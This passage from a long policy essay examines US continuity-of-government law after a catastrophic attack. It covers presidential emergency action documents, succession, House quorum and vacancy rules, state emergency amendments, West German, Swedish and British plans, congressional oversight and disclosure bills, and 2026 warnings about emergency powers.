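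Conaty is more interested in whether Congress and the courts could resist what he calls a "constitutional dictatorship" than in whether such an order would be lawful. He expects a president to describe the use of troops at home as part of defending the country. Since everyone agrees that a president may repel an attack, legislators would have trouble showing where defense ended and military rule began. Judges might refuse to hear the dispute.

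Conaty's conclusion that resistance would fail is compatible with the Brennan Center's, because an order can be illegal and still succeed. His conclusion is most convincing for the first days after an attack, when only the executive branch would know what was happening, and less so for later months, when surviving judges, governors and legislators could compare what they knew and officials would have to decide whether to keep obeying. He studied plans for an attack that would have crippled the whole country. A president who tried to use the same orders after losing one city would face many more people able to object.

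### The risk of too little power

The law could also prevent a president from doing things that nearly everyone would want. In *Rethinking the Federal Emergency Powers Regime*, Landau (2023) argues that critics of emergency power have focused on "overreach", when presidents abuse it, and neglected "underreach", when they cannot or will not deal with a crisis. American emergency law is scattered across many statutes, each written for a particular problem, so a new kind of crisis may fall outside all of them. Landau's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, during which the Supreme Court struck down several of President Biden's major measures.

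That example is open to dispute, because Congress could meet throughout the pandemic and could have passed the measures itself. A supporter of the rulings would see the law working as intended. Landau's point applies more clearly to rationing after an attack. No statute lets a president ration food to households, although fair rationing could keep a month of hunger from becoming a famine. To obey the law strictly, a president would have to wait for Congress. Acting without it would set a precedent that a worse president could use.

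Landau proposes broader and more coherent grants of power, combined with stronger control by Congress and the courts. Goitein compares standby statutes to a patient's advance instructions to doctors, because Congress decides in calm conditions what a president may do when Congress has no time to act. Congress could write such instructions for food, fuel and shelter, with an end date and a duty to report, and a president would have less reason to claim inherent power over them. But if Barrett is right, Congress cannot authorize the suspension of habeas corpus in advance, because Congress itself must decide that an invasion or rebellion has happened. The detention of citizens would still depend on whether enough legislators had survived to vote for suspension.

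## Which legislatures, courts and successors could act after an attack

The engineer in Denver would depend on whoever survived to sign an order, vote on it or hear her petition. American law prepares some institutions for heavy losses much better than it prepares others. The presidency has a long line of successors and the federal courts are spread across the country, but the House of Representatives has no quick way to replace members who die.

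### The presidential line

Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House follows the vice president. The president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, is next, followed by the heads of the fifteen cabinet departments, from State to Homeland Security. Nearly all eighteen people in the line of succession work within a few miles of one another.

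The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003) opens with a scenario set at 11:30 a.m. on an inauguration day. The commission was a private panel that two research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, convened after September 11, 2001. Presidential succession is vulnerable at that time because Congress, the Supreme Court and the incoming president are about to gather in one place, the old cabinet is leaving, and the Senate has usually not confirmed the new one.

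Even a clear successor might soon be replaced. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession* describes "bumping", in which someone higher in the line displaces an acting president. If the treasury secretary took over after an attack and the House then elected a new Speaker, the Speaker could claim the presidency. The Contrarian's *Our Perilous Succession Process* identifies a conflict of interest, since a Speaker could use the threat of bumping to control the acting president. Federal agencies might also receive a PEAD signed by one acting president and, days later, its revocation by another.

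The Speaker's place in the line of succession may be unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress decide which "Officer" acts as president, and critics since James Madison have argued that the word does not cover legislators. The Fordham Law School Rule of Law Clinic (2022) lists this among the flaws of the Presidential Succession Act, along with bad incentives and results that might lack democratic legitimacy. If the critics are right, anyone subject to an order that a Speaker signed as acting president could challenge it in court.

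Succession is harder to settle when a president is injured than when the president is killed. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but the cabinet cannot do this alone if the vice president is dead. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 covers a disabled president but does not specify who decides that the president is disabled.

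The commission recommended removing congressional leaders from the line of succession and adding officers who live outside Washington, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. A successor commission, which the institutes set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, kept only the first proposal, according to The Contrarian. That change would prevent a Speaker from displacing a cabinet officer who was already acting as president, but every successor would still work in Washington.

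### What counts as a quorum

A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a legislature to act. The Constitution sets it at "a Majority of each" house but does not specify whether empty seats count. The House stopped counting them in 1861, after Southern members had left. *House Practice*, the House's manual, puts the quorum at 218 when all 435 seats are full and 217 when deaths or resignations have reduced the membership to 432. The Speaker announces the new total, and members cannot appeal.

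If a quorum is a majority of the surviving members, deaths alone cannot stop the House from meeting. If five members survived, three would be a quorum. Critics of this reading think the framers meant a majority of all the seats, in which case the House could do nothing until special elections brought it back to 218 members.

Members who are alive but cannot attend still count toward the total, so their absence can prevent the House from reaching a quorum. In 2005 the House voted 220 to 195 to adopt a rule for this situation. If a call of the House lasting more than 72 hours fails to produce a quorum, the sergeant-at-arms gives the Speaker and the party leaders a report confirming that a catastrophe is the cause. If a second call, lasting more than 24 hours, also fails, the members who answered it become the "provisional number of the House", and a majority of them is a quorum. This number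 rises as other members arrive.

The figures below are illustrative.

| Condition of the House | Members counted | Quorum | Votes that could pass a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 435 members alive and well | 435 | 218 | 110 |
| 300 dead, 135 able to attend | 135 | 68 | 35 |
| 300 dead, 100 disabled, 35 able to attend | 135 | 68 | None, because only 35 can come |
| The same House under the 2005 rule | 35 | 18 | 10 |

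Brian Baird, a former Democratic congressman who has worked on the problem since 2001, called the rule "totally unconstitutional" in Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026). He objects that whoever survives becomes the House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives*, a member raised the constitutional point when the House adopted the rule.

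The rule's defenders can rely on the House's power to set its own procedures. In 1892 the Supreme Court let the House choose how to establish that a quorum was present, but added that it could not use its rules to ignore a constitutional limit. That leaves the 2005 rule in real doubt, because it stops counting people whom voters elected and who are still alive. As of June 2020 nobody had used it or challenged it in court, according to Marquette (2020), in *What’s in a House quorum?*

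If those ten members voted to suspend habeas corpus, the Senate would also have to pass the bill. The Senate has no provisional quorum rule, so it could not pass the bill if fifty-one senators were incapacitated. If it did pass the bill, a judge would have to decide whether Congress had acted at all. The House rule also takes more than four days to take effect, and by then a president could have signed every PEAD.

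A small House could also choose a president. If twenty representatives survived and all could attend, eleven would be a quorum, and six of those eleven could elect a Speaker, who could then take over as acting president from a cabinet secretary.

### Refilling the House

Most governors can fill a Senate seat temporarily, but the Constitution requires an election to fill a vacant House seat, which usually takes months. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Vacancies* gives the example of Donald Payne Jr. of New Jersey, whose seat stayed empty for 147 days after he died in April 2024.

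Congress passed a law in 2005 to fill House vacancies faster after a disaster. When the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies, the states must generally hold special elections within 49 days. GAO's *Elections* (2024) reports that about half of the state election officials who responded to its survey did not know of the law. Roll Call's *‘Eye-opening, to say the least’* (2024) gives the preliminary figure as 15 out of 27. Some officials also doubted that they could meet the deadline. After an attack, some voters would be displaced and some polling places might be destroyed.

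In 2003 the commission proposed a constitutional amendment that would let Congress provide for temporary members to replace representatives and senators who had died and stand in for those who were disabled. It suggested choosing them from lists that each member had drawn up in advance. The later commission also recommended temporary replacements for any House member who died. Its co-chair presented its recommendations to a House committee in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* (Shalala, 2022). One of its members wrote in Straight Arrow News that a special election would follow in four to five months. Under an amendment that legislators proposed in 2024, members would list possible successors and the governor would pick one.

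Rogers (2022), who worked with the House committee chairmen on continuity after the 2001 attacks, told the same committee that the House has always rejected appointment in favor of popular election. This objection is serious because every representative since 1789 has won an election, and a governor from the other party could use appointments to change who controls the chamber.

But waiting for elections can also change which party controls the House. In 2017 a gunman attacked Republicans at baseball practice, and in 2018 a train carrying Republican legislators to a retreat hit a truck. If one party holds 220 seats and the other 215, the deaths of six majority members would shift control before any election. The survivors of a larger attack would be whoever happened to be away from the Capitol, so although they had all been elected, they would not be a fair sample of the country. Filling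 the empty seats with temporary members would probably represent the public better for a few months, especially if each dead member had chosen the list of possible replacements. Congress has not sent any of these amendments to the states.

### Enduring constitutional government

The official plan for keeping all three branches working is called enduring constitutional government. The name dates back to at least June 1992, when George H.W. Bush used it as the title of a directive, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The White House's *Directive on National Continuity Policy* (2007), also known as NSPD-51, defines it as a "cooperative effort" among the executive, legislative and judicial branches to preserve the constitutional framework and their ability to carry out their duties, and to provide for orderly succession. The president coordinates the effort "as a matter of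 comity", meaning a courtesy between equals.

The directive also gives the president the task of leading the federal government's activities "for ensuring constitutional government", but it gives the president no new power over Congress or the courts. Read alone, the quoted phrase could mean that a president takes charge of the other branches after a catastrophe, but the rest of the text makes each branch responsible for its own continuity and requires officials to follow existing law, including the Succession Act.

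The directive also does little to keep Congress and the courts working. Executive agencies must be operating at another site within twelve hours and able to continue for up to 30 days. The directive sets no such standard for the other two branches, and a president could not impose one on them anyway. The executive could therefore be the only branch working when the cooperative effort among the three is meant to begin. The directive does not explain what the president should do if Congress or the courts cannot function. The annexes may explain this, but most are classified, and the White House has refused to show them to some members of Congress.

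Presidents have issued newer policies since 2007, most recently in January 2025. According to Issue One, a political reform advocacy group, the original commission found that none of the three branches had adequate plans.

### What courts could do

Federal trial judges work in every state, so some would almost certainly survive an attack and could hear petitions like the engineer's. A 2005 law also lets a federal court sit outside its own district in an emergency, which would help prisoners whose local courthouse had been destroyed.

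The top of the judiciary is much easier to destroy. In an interview with Kosar (2026), *What Happens If Congress Gets Blown Up?*, John Fortier, who was executive director of both commissions, recalled that the justices were in the Supreme Court building with the chief judges of the federal circuits on September 11, 2001. Someone whispered to the chief justice, who left for a safe place.

By statute, the Supreme Court needs six justices to hear a case. If only four survived and they did not expect a quorum by the next term, they would have to leave most lower court judgments in place. The rulings of each regional appeals court would then in effect be final. Two of those courts disagreed about José Padilla's detention, so a citizen in one region might go free while another, held under the same order, stayed in prison.

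The president could fill the empty seats without Senate confirmation, because the Constitution allows temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess. In 2014 the Supreme Court left open the possibility that even a very short recess would be enough if a national catastrophe had made the Senate unavailable. Those judges would serve until the end of the Senate's next session. This might be the only way to restore the court quickly, but it would let the president who had signed the emergency orders choose the judges who ruled on them.

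### The states and "enemy attack"

Under Plan D-Minus, a state that lost its legislature would have had more trouble keeping federal officials from taking over. Governors have broad emergency powers, but *State Constitutions and Legislative Continuity in a 9/11 World* (Daleo 2009) cites a 1960s study that found nineteen states where only the legislature could suspend a law. In Maryland, if the governor and lieutenant governor both die, the legislature elects a new governor, which it cannot do without a quorum.

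Many state quorum rules are stricter than the House's. New Jersey counts empty seats, so a bill always needs 41 votes in the General Assembly and 21 in the Senate. If only 40 Assembly members survived an attack, the legislature could not change a law or approve new spending.

In 1959 the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization sent states a model constitutional amendment, drafted with help from Columbia University. It would have required legislatures to provide for temporary successors to public offices and to take other measures "necessary and proper" to keep government running after an enemy attack. Legislatures could depart from the state constitution where they judged that following it would be impracticable or cause undue delay. The drafters meant that judgment to be final, with no appeal to a state court, though the federal Constitution would still protect people's rights. They argued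 that a working civil government would make martial law unnecessary.

Thirty-five states adopted the model or something like it between 1959 and 1966, with little organized opposition. Daleo writes that fourteen did so on November 8, 1960, but his own list dates only ten to that year. The list puts South Carolina in 1961 and Utah in 1964, and he counts Maryland and Oregon among the states with no such provision. South Carolina's date is probably later because its legislature has to ratify an amendment after the voters approve it. Ten is therefore the safer count of states whose amendments took effect in 1960.

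Some states added limits of their own.

| State | Limit on the emergency power |
|---|---|
| Texas | The legislature cannot touch the state bill of rights |
| Washington | It can depart only from listed sections, such as those on quorums and the seat of government |
| Rhode Island | The powers and any laws made under them end two years after the attack begins |
| Michigan and Missouri | Elections for temporarily filled offices must follow as soon as possible |
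| Virginia | Two-fifths of each house must meet, and their laws lapse 30 days after a normal quorum can gather |

Virginia's rule for a reduced legislature is the most careful, because it sets a minimum number of members and makes the laws they pass expire once a full legislature can replace those laws. The US House rule has no minimum and does not make such laws expire.

The words "enemy attack" may be the weakest part of these provisions. In most of the states, the provisions don't apply after an earthquake or a natural epidemic, however many legislators it kills, and if an epidemic's origin is unknown, it might be impossible to tell whether an enemy was responsible. Louisiana, Montana, New York and Utah also cover other disasters. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has considered how "enemy attack" would apply to AI.

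### Substitute legislators

The amendments did little by themselves, because legislatures still had to pass laws to use them. By 2009 eleven states had relaxed their quorum rules by statute and eleven had provided for unelected substitutes, with eight states in both groups. Arkansas did both without ever adopting a constitutional provision, so its laws are the most open to challenge.

The quorum laws could produce a tiny legislature. If only three members of Alabama's 105-seat house attended after an attack, two of them could pass a bill. Arizona's law has much the same effect because it requires a majority of the members who convene.

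The substitutes avoid that problem by keeping the seats full. Under the model law, each legislator names and ranks three to seven "emergency interim successors." They must meet the same age and residence requirements as the legislator, and the state enters their names in a public journal. If an enemy attack makes the legislator unavailable, the highest-ranked successor who can reach the session takes over, with full voting powers, until the legislator returns or someone is properly chosen to fill the seat. The governor may call the legislature together; otherwise it meets automatically after ninety days. Substitutes can serve for at most two years.

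In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court advised that the state's version of the law was constitutional. Delaware also seems to take the law seriously. By May 2008 about 80 percent of its representatives had named at least three successors, each of whom received a certificate. South Carolina had a similar law, but in 2005 a newspaper could not find any legislator there who had listed successors, and the Speaker thought the law might have been repealed.

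A legislature of substitutes would be more representative than a handful of survivors, because it would have a member from every district and roughly the same balance of parties as before the attack. But voters would not have elected the substitutes, and the legislators' choices in Delaware were often personal. About half named a spouse, son or daughter. One named his opponent in the last election, whom some of his constituents had supported. Daleo would bar close relatives, which seems right, since seats passed to spouses and children would look inherited.

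Substitutes are easiest to defend as caretakers who keep money and supplies moving until an election. Their mandate is much too weak to justify permanent changes to the law, and two years is a long time for them to serve as caretakers.

### West Germany, Sweden and Britain

West Germany and Sweden planned to replace parliament with a smaller body of its members, chosen before the emergency. Britain planned to hand power to individuals.

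| | Who chooses the members | What they may not change | How normal government returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany's Joint Committee | Bundestag parties in proportion to their seats, and each state government | The constitution, or the role of the Constitutional Court | Parliament can end the emergency or repeal the committee's laws at any time, and the laws lapse six months after the emergency |
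| Sweden's War Delegation | Parliament | Decisions on whether to hold or postpone elections | The delegation or the government can restore parliament |
| Britain's regional commissioners | The government | No known limit | No known date or required vote |

West Germany added the Joint Committee to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1968. Two thirds of its members, who numbered 33 in 1968, come from the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and one third from the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. The Bundestag members cannot be federal ministers, and the Bundesrat members do not have to follow their state governments' instructions. The committee had a place in the government bunker in the Ahr valley, south of Bonn, where politicians had rehearsed as an emergency parliament in 1966, before the committee had any legal basis.

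The committee can take over only if it finds, by two thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of its members, that the Bundestag cannot meet in time or has no quorum. The obvious weakness is that the people who would gain power decide whether the condition has been met. The two-thirds requirement reduces this risk, since one party would rarely control that many seats. The Basic Law also requires the government to tell the committee about its plans for a state of defense, although some of the draft emergency laws remained secret.

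Elections are less well protected. A Bundestag term that would expire during a state of defense instead runs until six months after the emergency ends. The full parliament can end the emergency, but only if it can meet.

Sweden's War Delegation consists of the Speaker and fifty other members of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, which elects them for each term. In wartime, the members of the Advisory Council on Foreign Affairs, a body of leading legislators, decide whether to activate the delegation, which cannot activate itself. If the council cannot meet, the government decides. If war is only threatening, the prime minister must take part in the decision. Once active, the delegation has nearly all of the Riksdag's powers. Amending a fundamental law normally takes two votes with a general election between them, so the delegation could not quickly rewrite the constitution.

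The Swedish constitution also lets the government use parliament's powers if the delegation is lost, as far as necessary to protect the country and end the war. The government could not change the fundamental laws or the law on parliamentary elections. The provisions for returning to normal are weak because the constitution does not give the sidelined members of the Riksdag the power to recall themselves. They would have to wait for the delegation or the government to recall them.

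British planners expected an attack to destroy London and cut the regions off from one another. For much of the Cold War they intended to divide the country among about a dozen regional commissioners, usually government ministers, who would rule from bunkers with staffs of civil servants, soldiers and police. Officials kept a draft bill for Parliament to pass shortly before the war. It would have given ministers sweeping powers, which they could delegate to the commissioners. Most of the public learned about the bunkers in 1963, after anti-nuclear activists broke into one near Reading and published what they found.

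The idea came from the Second World War, when Britain appointed commissioners who could take control of a region if it lost contact with London. They never had to, and Parliament kept sitting and voted every year on whether to renew the government's emergency powers. Robert Jackson admired this wartime system. The later plan would have given a commissioner most of the powers of a state, and there would have been no legislature for the commissioner to answer to.

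## Secrecy and the dispute over congressional oversight

Legislators would have trouble checking emergency orders they have never read. No law requires the president to show PEADs to anyone in Congress, and there is no evidence that any committee has seen one.

### Who may read the documents

In peacetime the executive branch decides who reads PEADs. Readers need a Secret clearance and an official reason, so they must include the agency staff who draft the documents, the OLC lawyers who review them and the White House officials who keep them. Medish and McCleary (2026), in *It's the Power, Stupid*, cite a 2024 TIME investigation that described a book of drafts in a safe on the White House grounds, some with blanks for the date and circumstances. The career official who kept the book compared it to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in missing words.

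In *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*, Abramsky (2026) reported a belief that only a few very senior people, including the vice president, the defense secretary and the head of the CIA, have access to PEADs, and that they may not even acknowledge that the documents exist. Access to the complete set may be that limited, but many more people must know individual texts, since departments from Energy to Treasury were responsible for their own in 2004. The claim about acknowledgment is too strong, because the OLC has described the documents to Congress in public budget requests.

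Members of Congress do not need a clearance to read classified papers, but the executive branch can refuse to hand them over. A committee can respond with a subpoena, which usually leads to a long negotiation or a lawsuit.

When a president approves a covert operation to influence events abroad, such as arming rebels, a statute requires a written finding and a report to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight legislators: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two committees. No legislator has a similar legal right to learn of a secret plan to detain Americans at home.

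The comparison with covert operations is imperfect because a PEAD is a draft that a president might never sign, while a covert operation is something the government is about to do. The Pentagon doesn't routinely give Congress its war plans either, and presidents treat drafts and legal advice as confidential. But war plans mostly cover how soldiers use powers that everyone accepts, while some PEADs have claimed powers that Congress had refused to grant. PEADs are also finished legal documents, approved and filed, rather than an official's rough ideas.

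The executive branch's own review has sometimes failed. Medish and McCleary quote a May 1980 memorandum, held in the Carter Library, in which the director of FEMA discussed PEAD 5, the order for mobilizing the nation's resources. The director wrote that the order relied on the president's "implied" powers and lacked "a definitive legal basis", so it would be inappropriate to ask the Justice Department to clear it "at this time". At least then, the order did not get the legal review it especially needed. Medish and McCleary conclude that officials deliberately designed the whole portfolio to operate outside the law. One memorandum about one order is not enough evidence for that conclusion, and other PEADs, such as the substitute for the *Federal Register*, had a statutory basis.

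### The questions of 1987 and 2007

On July 5, 1987, the *Miami Herald* reported that Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, had helped draw up a plan to suspend the Constitution in a national crisis. Congress was then holding televised hearings on the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. North was the best-known witness.

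On July 13, Jack Brooks, a Democratic representative from Texas, asked North whether he had worked on plans for continuity of government after a major disaster. Senator Daniel Inouye, who was presiding, replied that the question touched on a highly sensitive and classified subject and asked Brooks to leave it alone. Brooks explained what he had read in the newspapers. Inouye stopped him again and said the members could arrange a closed session if they wanted to pursue it.

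Medish and McCleary write that Brooks "was gaveled into silence", but they leave out the offer of a closed session. The exchange is evidence of how Congress itself behaved, since Inouye, a Democrat leading an investigation of a Republican administration, protected the secret without waiting for the White House to ask. It does not show that the reported plan existed, or that it was a PEAD if it did.

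In July 2007 the White House refused, on national security grounds, to let Peter DeFazio read the classified annexes to George W. Bush's continuity directive in a secure room at the Capitol. DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, sat on the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversaw the department that coordinated much of this planning. The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, and another member, Christopher Carney, joined him in asking again, apparently without success.

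DeFazio sought the continuity annexes, which might not discuss PEADs, so his experience is only indirect evidence about access to the orders. Medish and McCleary mention a closer case, in which a senator they do not name sought the PEADs in 2024 and was also refused. If they are right, a Democratic administration withheld the PEADs from Congress, as a Republican one had withheld the annexes.

### Whether committees could read them safely

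The best argument for secrecy is that an enemy could use the plans. An attacker who knew which official would take over the telephone network, or which cables the government needed most, could strike them first. Someone with the exact text of an order could also forge one.

That argument justifies withholding some parts of the papers much better than others. Names, places and code words are useful to an attacker, but an enemy gains little from learning which statute the president would cite for rationing food. The government's classification also weakens the strongest version of the argument. Officials classified the portfolio as Secret, the level for information whose release could cause "serious" damage to national security, rather than Top Secret, the level for "exceptionally grave" damage. In 1983 Reagan officials even let a House subcommittee publish their draft of sweeping economic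 powers.

Publication might also cause alarm. People who read a draft order for mass arrests could reasonably wonder whether the government meant to use it, and during the Cold War a foreign government might have taken newly revised war orders as a sign that war was coming. Officials might also lose flexibility. Once a draft is public, opponents can campaign against it and supporters can demand that the president use it, before anyone knows what the emergency will be. Drafters might respond by putting less on paper, and a president would have to improvise after an attack.

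These are mostly objections to telling the public. If only committees read the documents, the public is unlikely to be alarmed unless a member leaks them, and the intelligence committees already keep secrets at least as dangerous. The risk of a leak does grow with the number of readers. The current proposal names six committees and adds any others with jurisdiction, for a total of well over a hundred legislators plus staff. A president who was seriously worried about leaks could reasonably ask to start with the two intelligence committees. Showing the documents to committees would still reduce flexibility, since members might press officials to withdraw an order, but the purpose of showing legislators an order is to let them object.

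Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* (2020) argues that members of Congress who knew how the executive branch interpreted its powers could respond with legislation, budget decisions and questions to nominees. It also recalls the secret Justice Department memoranda that approved the CIA's torture of detainees and the warrantless wiretapping of Americans after September 11, 2001. The public learned of the memoranda through leaks, and the department then withdrew some of their most extreme conclusions. The OLC, which clears PEADs, wrote the main memoranda, so its approval of a secret order is less reassuring than it sounds.

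Oversight can fail even when committee members have access. In 2003 the White House briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the wiretapping program. He wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate it because he was not a lawyer or a technician and was not allowed to consult anyone who was. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the program continued. Legislators reading PEADs would need to have their own lawyers present.

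The committees' silence could also be used against them. Under Robert Jackson's framework, a president's claim is stronger when Congress has seemed to go along with it. If committees were given a copy of an order to detain citizens and did nothing for ten years, government lawyers might tell a court that Congress had accepted it. A disclosure law should therefore state that receiving a document does not count as approving it.

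### West Germany's drawer laws

West Germany had secret emergency laws, and later passed public ones that served many of the same purposes. The Basic Law of 1949 made little provision for war, and the Western Allies kept the right to protect their troops in the country until German law gave German authorities enough power to do so. In 1960 the interior minister, Gerhard Schröder, proposed an amendment, describing an emergency as the "hour of the executive". The amendment needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, and the opposition Social Democrats refused to support it or the next draft.

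Officials had meanwhile secretly prepared emergency ordinances for the government to issue if war came. Germans called them *Schubladengesetze*, "drawer laws", after the office drawers where they were to be kept. They were very similar to PEADs. Some reportedly restricted the press and allowed detention without a judge's order, which the Basic Law did not permit. The ordinances became public in the mid-1960s, when trade unionists, students and professors were already campaigning against the open proposals. The disclosure gave the campaigners good reason to distrust the government's assurances.

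The two largest parties formed a coalition in December 1966, which gave them enough votes to amend the constitution. After tens of thousands of people marched in Bonn, the Bundestag passed the emergency amendments on May 30, 1968, by 384 votes to 100. The final text was much more restrained than Schröder's. It gave emergency lawmaking to the Joint Committee instead of leaving it to the government, protected strikes, and recognized a right to resist anyone who tried to abolish the constitutional order. It also made it easier for the government to open mail and tap telephones.

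East German and Soviet planners could read all this in the newspapers, and there is no sign that it helped them. The open debate caused alarm, mostly about what the laws would do, and the objections improved them. Exposure of the drawer laws was only one cause of the result. The Allies would not give up their reserved rights until West Germany had a law of its own, and the coalition supplied votes that earlier governments had lacked. Some drafts stayed secret. The German experience is therefore a good argument for publishing who would hold power and which rights would survive, but a weaker one for publishing every order.

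### Bills to disclose PEADs to Congress

On July 22, 2020, Democratic Senators Edward Markey and Michael Bennet introduced a bill that dealt only with PEADs. The U.S. Senate's *REIGN Act of 2020* (2020) would have given the president 15 days to send the existing documents to committees, and 30 days to send each new or revised one after officials approved it. It set no deadline for declassifying the documents, so the public would not have seen them. The bill died in committee with three sponsors, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's *REIGN Act of 2020* (2020).

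In 2020, House Democrats put a disclosure section into a much larger bill, the Protecting Our Democracy Act (*H.R. 8363*). The House passed a later version in December 2021 by 220 votes to 208, but the Senate never voted on it. At least two bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027 have disclosure sections. One of them, H.R. 5220, also has a section on the president's wartime powers over communications.

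The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8831* (2026), the newest Protecting Our Democracy Act. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, introduced it on May 14, 2026, with about 100 co-sponsors from his party. Section 2263 would give the president 15 days after enactment to "submit to the appropriate congressional committees all presidential emergency action documents" then in existence. The president would also have to submit new and revised documents within 30 days of "the conclusion of the process for approval, adoption, or revision". The documents would go to each chamber's intelligence, judiciary and government oversight committees, plus any other committee whose subject a document covers.

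The section applies to the roughly 56 documents the OLC described in its 2018 budget request and to anything else officials label a PEAD. It also covers any document that fits the OLC's definition, so an administration could not avoid the law by renaming its papers. That wording might also cover the separate military orders that William Arkin suspects exist.

The drafters copied the 2020 text almost word for word, including its gaps. A president could approve a new order and sign it the next day, and the committees would have no right to a copy for 30 days. The section does not require the president to tell Congress when a PEAD is signed, guarantee that members can bring their own lawyers, or state that receiving a document does not count as approving it. Elsewhere, the bill would make the OLC publish only its legal opinions on budget and spending law, so the reasoning behind a PEAD could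 stay secret.

The House referred H.R. 8831 to nine committees. Like all pending bills, it will lapse if it has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins.

### The warnings of 2026

Several former officials warned in 2026 that Donald Trump might use PEADs to keep control of Congress after the November elections, though none of them claimed to have read a current PEAD.

According to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Official Sounds Alarm on ‘Doomsday’ Plan White House Can Exploit*, Miles Taylor, who resigned as chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security in 2019, wrote about a "Doomsday Book" of prepared orders that "still allegedly exist". A senior official who had "held the keys" to the book told Taylor he feared that a returning Trump would turn its powers on citizens, and imagined federal forces around polling places. This is good evidence that a knowledgeable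 official was frightened, but the account is second-hand and describes what the official thought might happen, not the contents of an order.

By July 15 Taylor was warning that Trump planned to soon invoke emergency powers he had no authority to use, according to Raw Story's *Trump prepares 'Doomsday' option despite 'drooling incompetence'* (2026). The White House did not respond when The Daily Beast asked about Taylor's concerns. The Raw Story article also repeated a columnist's claim that Stephen Miller, as White House counsel, oversaw the process for using PEADs. The claim about his role is doubtful because Miller was deputy chief of staff, as the article's photo caption shows.

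In *Emergency Planning*, Jonathan Winer (2026), a former senior State Department official, imagined Trump rejecting election results in certain places, federal agents seizing ballots, and protests spreading across the country. Trump would then order arrests, declare a national emergency and finally sign PEADs. Winer wrote that this was "not prediction" and acknowledged that the documents' current contents are classified. He based his account of what the orders might do on declassified papers from earlier periods. He overstated the documents' legal effect when he wrote that a president could activate them to override legal constraints. His advice, which did not depend on that claim, was for governors to decide in advance to certify results under state law and for state attorneys general to draft their lawsuits before they needed them.

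Mark Medish, a former member of Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff, and McCleary, the former Carter aide, published an essay on August 17 listing ten ways that Trump might subvert an election. They put PEADs ninth, as the most extreme. They wrote that every important fact in the essay was in the public record, so readers can check it, but it draws on no inside knowledge of today's documents. McCleary told Abramsky that there was "a pretty firm belief" that PEADs provide for detention. The FBI's files show that they did in the 1960s and 1970s, but his belief is not evidence that they still do in 2026.

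Medish and McCleary also argued that signing a PEAD "requires nothing public at all". This is true of an order based on inherent power, and agents could start acting on it before anyone else knew. If the president relied on powers that depend on a national emergency, however, the law would require a public declaration. Even without a declaration, mass arrests would not stay hidden for long, and federal judges can block an order within a day or two, as they did with Trump's first travel ban in January 2017.

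Two former Democratic legislators, Richard Gephardt and Timothy Wirth, gave a similar warning in June. According to *The Warning America Can't Afford to Ignore* (Abramsky, 2026), Wirth expected some kind of national emergency shortly before or after the election. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center also thought an emergency declaration was possible, but she expected courts to strike down plainly unconstitutional acts and was cautiously optimistic that the elections would be free and fair. She pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in four cases involving declared emergencies that the laws Trump cited did not give him the powers he claimed.

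### The activists' draft order

Some of the confusion came from a different document, a 17-page draft executive order that allies of Trump were circulating. On February 26, 2026, the Washington Post reported that they wanted him to declare a national emergency and issue rules for the coming elections, according to The Fulcrum's *To Save Democracy, Congress Must Curtail the President's Emergency Powers*. The draft cited alleged Chinese interference in the 2020 election and would have banned mail ballots and voting machines, among other things, as the Brennan Center noted.

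This draft was not a PEAD. Private activists were circulating it, the press described its contents, and there is no sign that the OLC had cleared it or that anyone had added it to the classified portfolio. According to Lawfare, the activists told reporters that they were coordinating with the White House. Trump told PBS that he had not read the draft and would not declare an emergency. The draft is evidence that some of his supporters wanted him to use emergency powers over an election, but it is not evidence of what PEADs contain. If anything, the fact that its supporters needed to write a new order suggests that they did not already have a suitable one.

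### After the midterms

Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections on November 3. By November 7, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* estimated that they would hold about 256 of the 435 House seats and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. On election night Trump claimed that Republicans would have won "IN A LANDSLIDE" had he been on the ballot (Williams 2026, *Trump claims GOP would have won 'IN A LANDSLIDE'*). Three days later he named Miller his chief of staff, and he ordered a Justice Department investigation concerning threats of impeachment. The Associated Press' *Trump focuses on beautifying Washington as Republicans reckon with midterm losses* reported that he seemed more interested in his building projects in the capital than in the defeat. As of early December there was no public sign that he had declared an emergency over the results or signed a PEAD.

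The outcome counts against Wirth's expectation but is only weak evidence about the more cautious warnings. Medish and McCleary had told Abramsky they hoped for a Republican defeat large enough to make using emergency powers politically impossible, and the defeat was very large. In one of their scenarios, officials keep five or six newly elected Democrats off the House roll on January 3. With 256 Democrats and about 179 Republicans, officials would have to exclude nearly eighty to erase the majority. The election doesn't show what Trump would have done after losing the House by three seats.

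The result also means Democrats will be able to pass a disclosure bill like H.R. 8831 in the House, and perhaps in the Senate if they can overcome a filibuster. They will be far short of the 290 representatives and 67 senators needed to override a veto if everyone votes. They might do better by attaching the disclosure requirement to a spending or defense bill that Trump wants to sign. The new committee chairs can also ask for the emergency action documents, as DeFazio asked for the annexes, but this time with the power to issue subpoenas and cut the budget of the office that reviews the documents.

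## What emergency rule has done in practice

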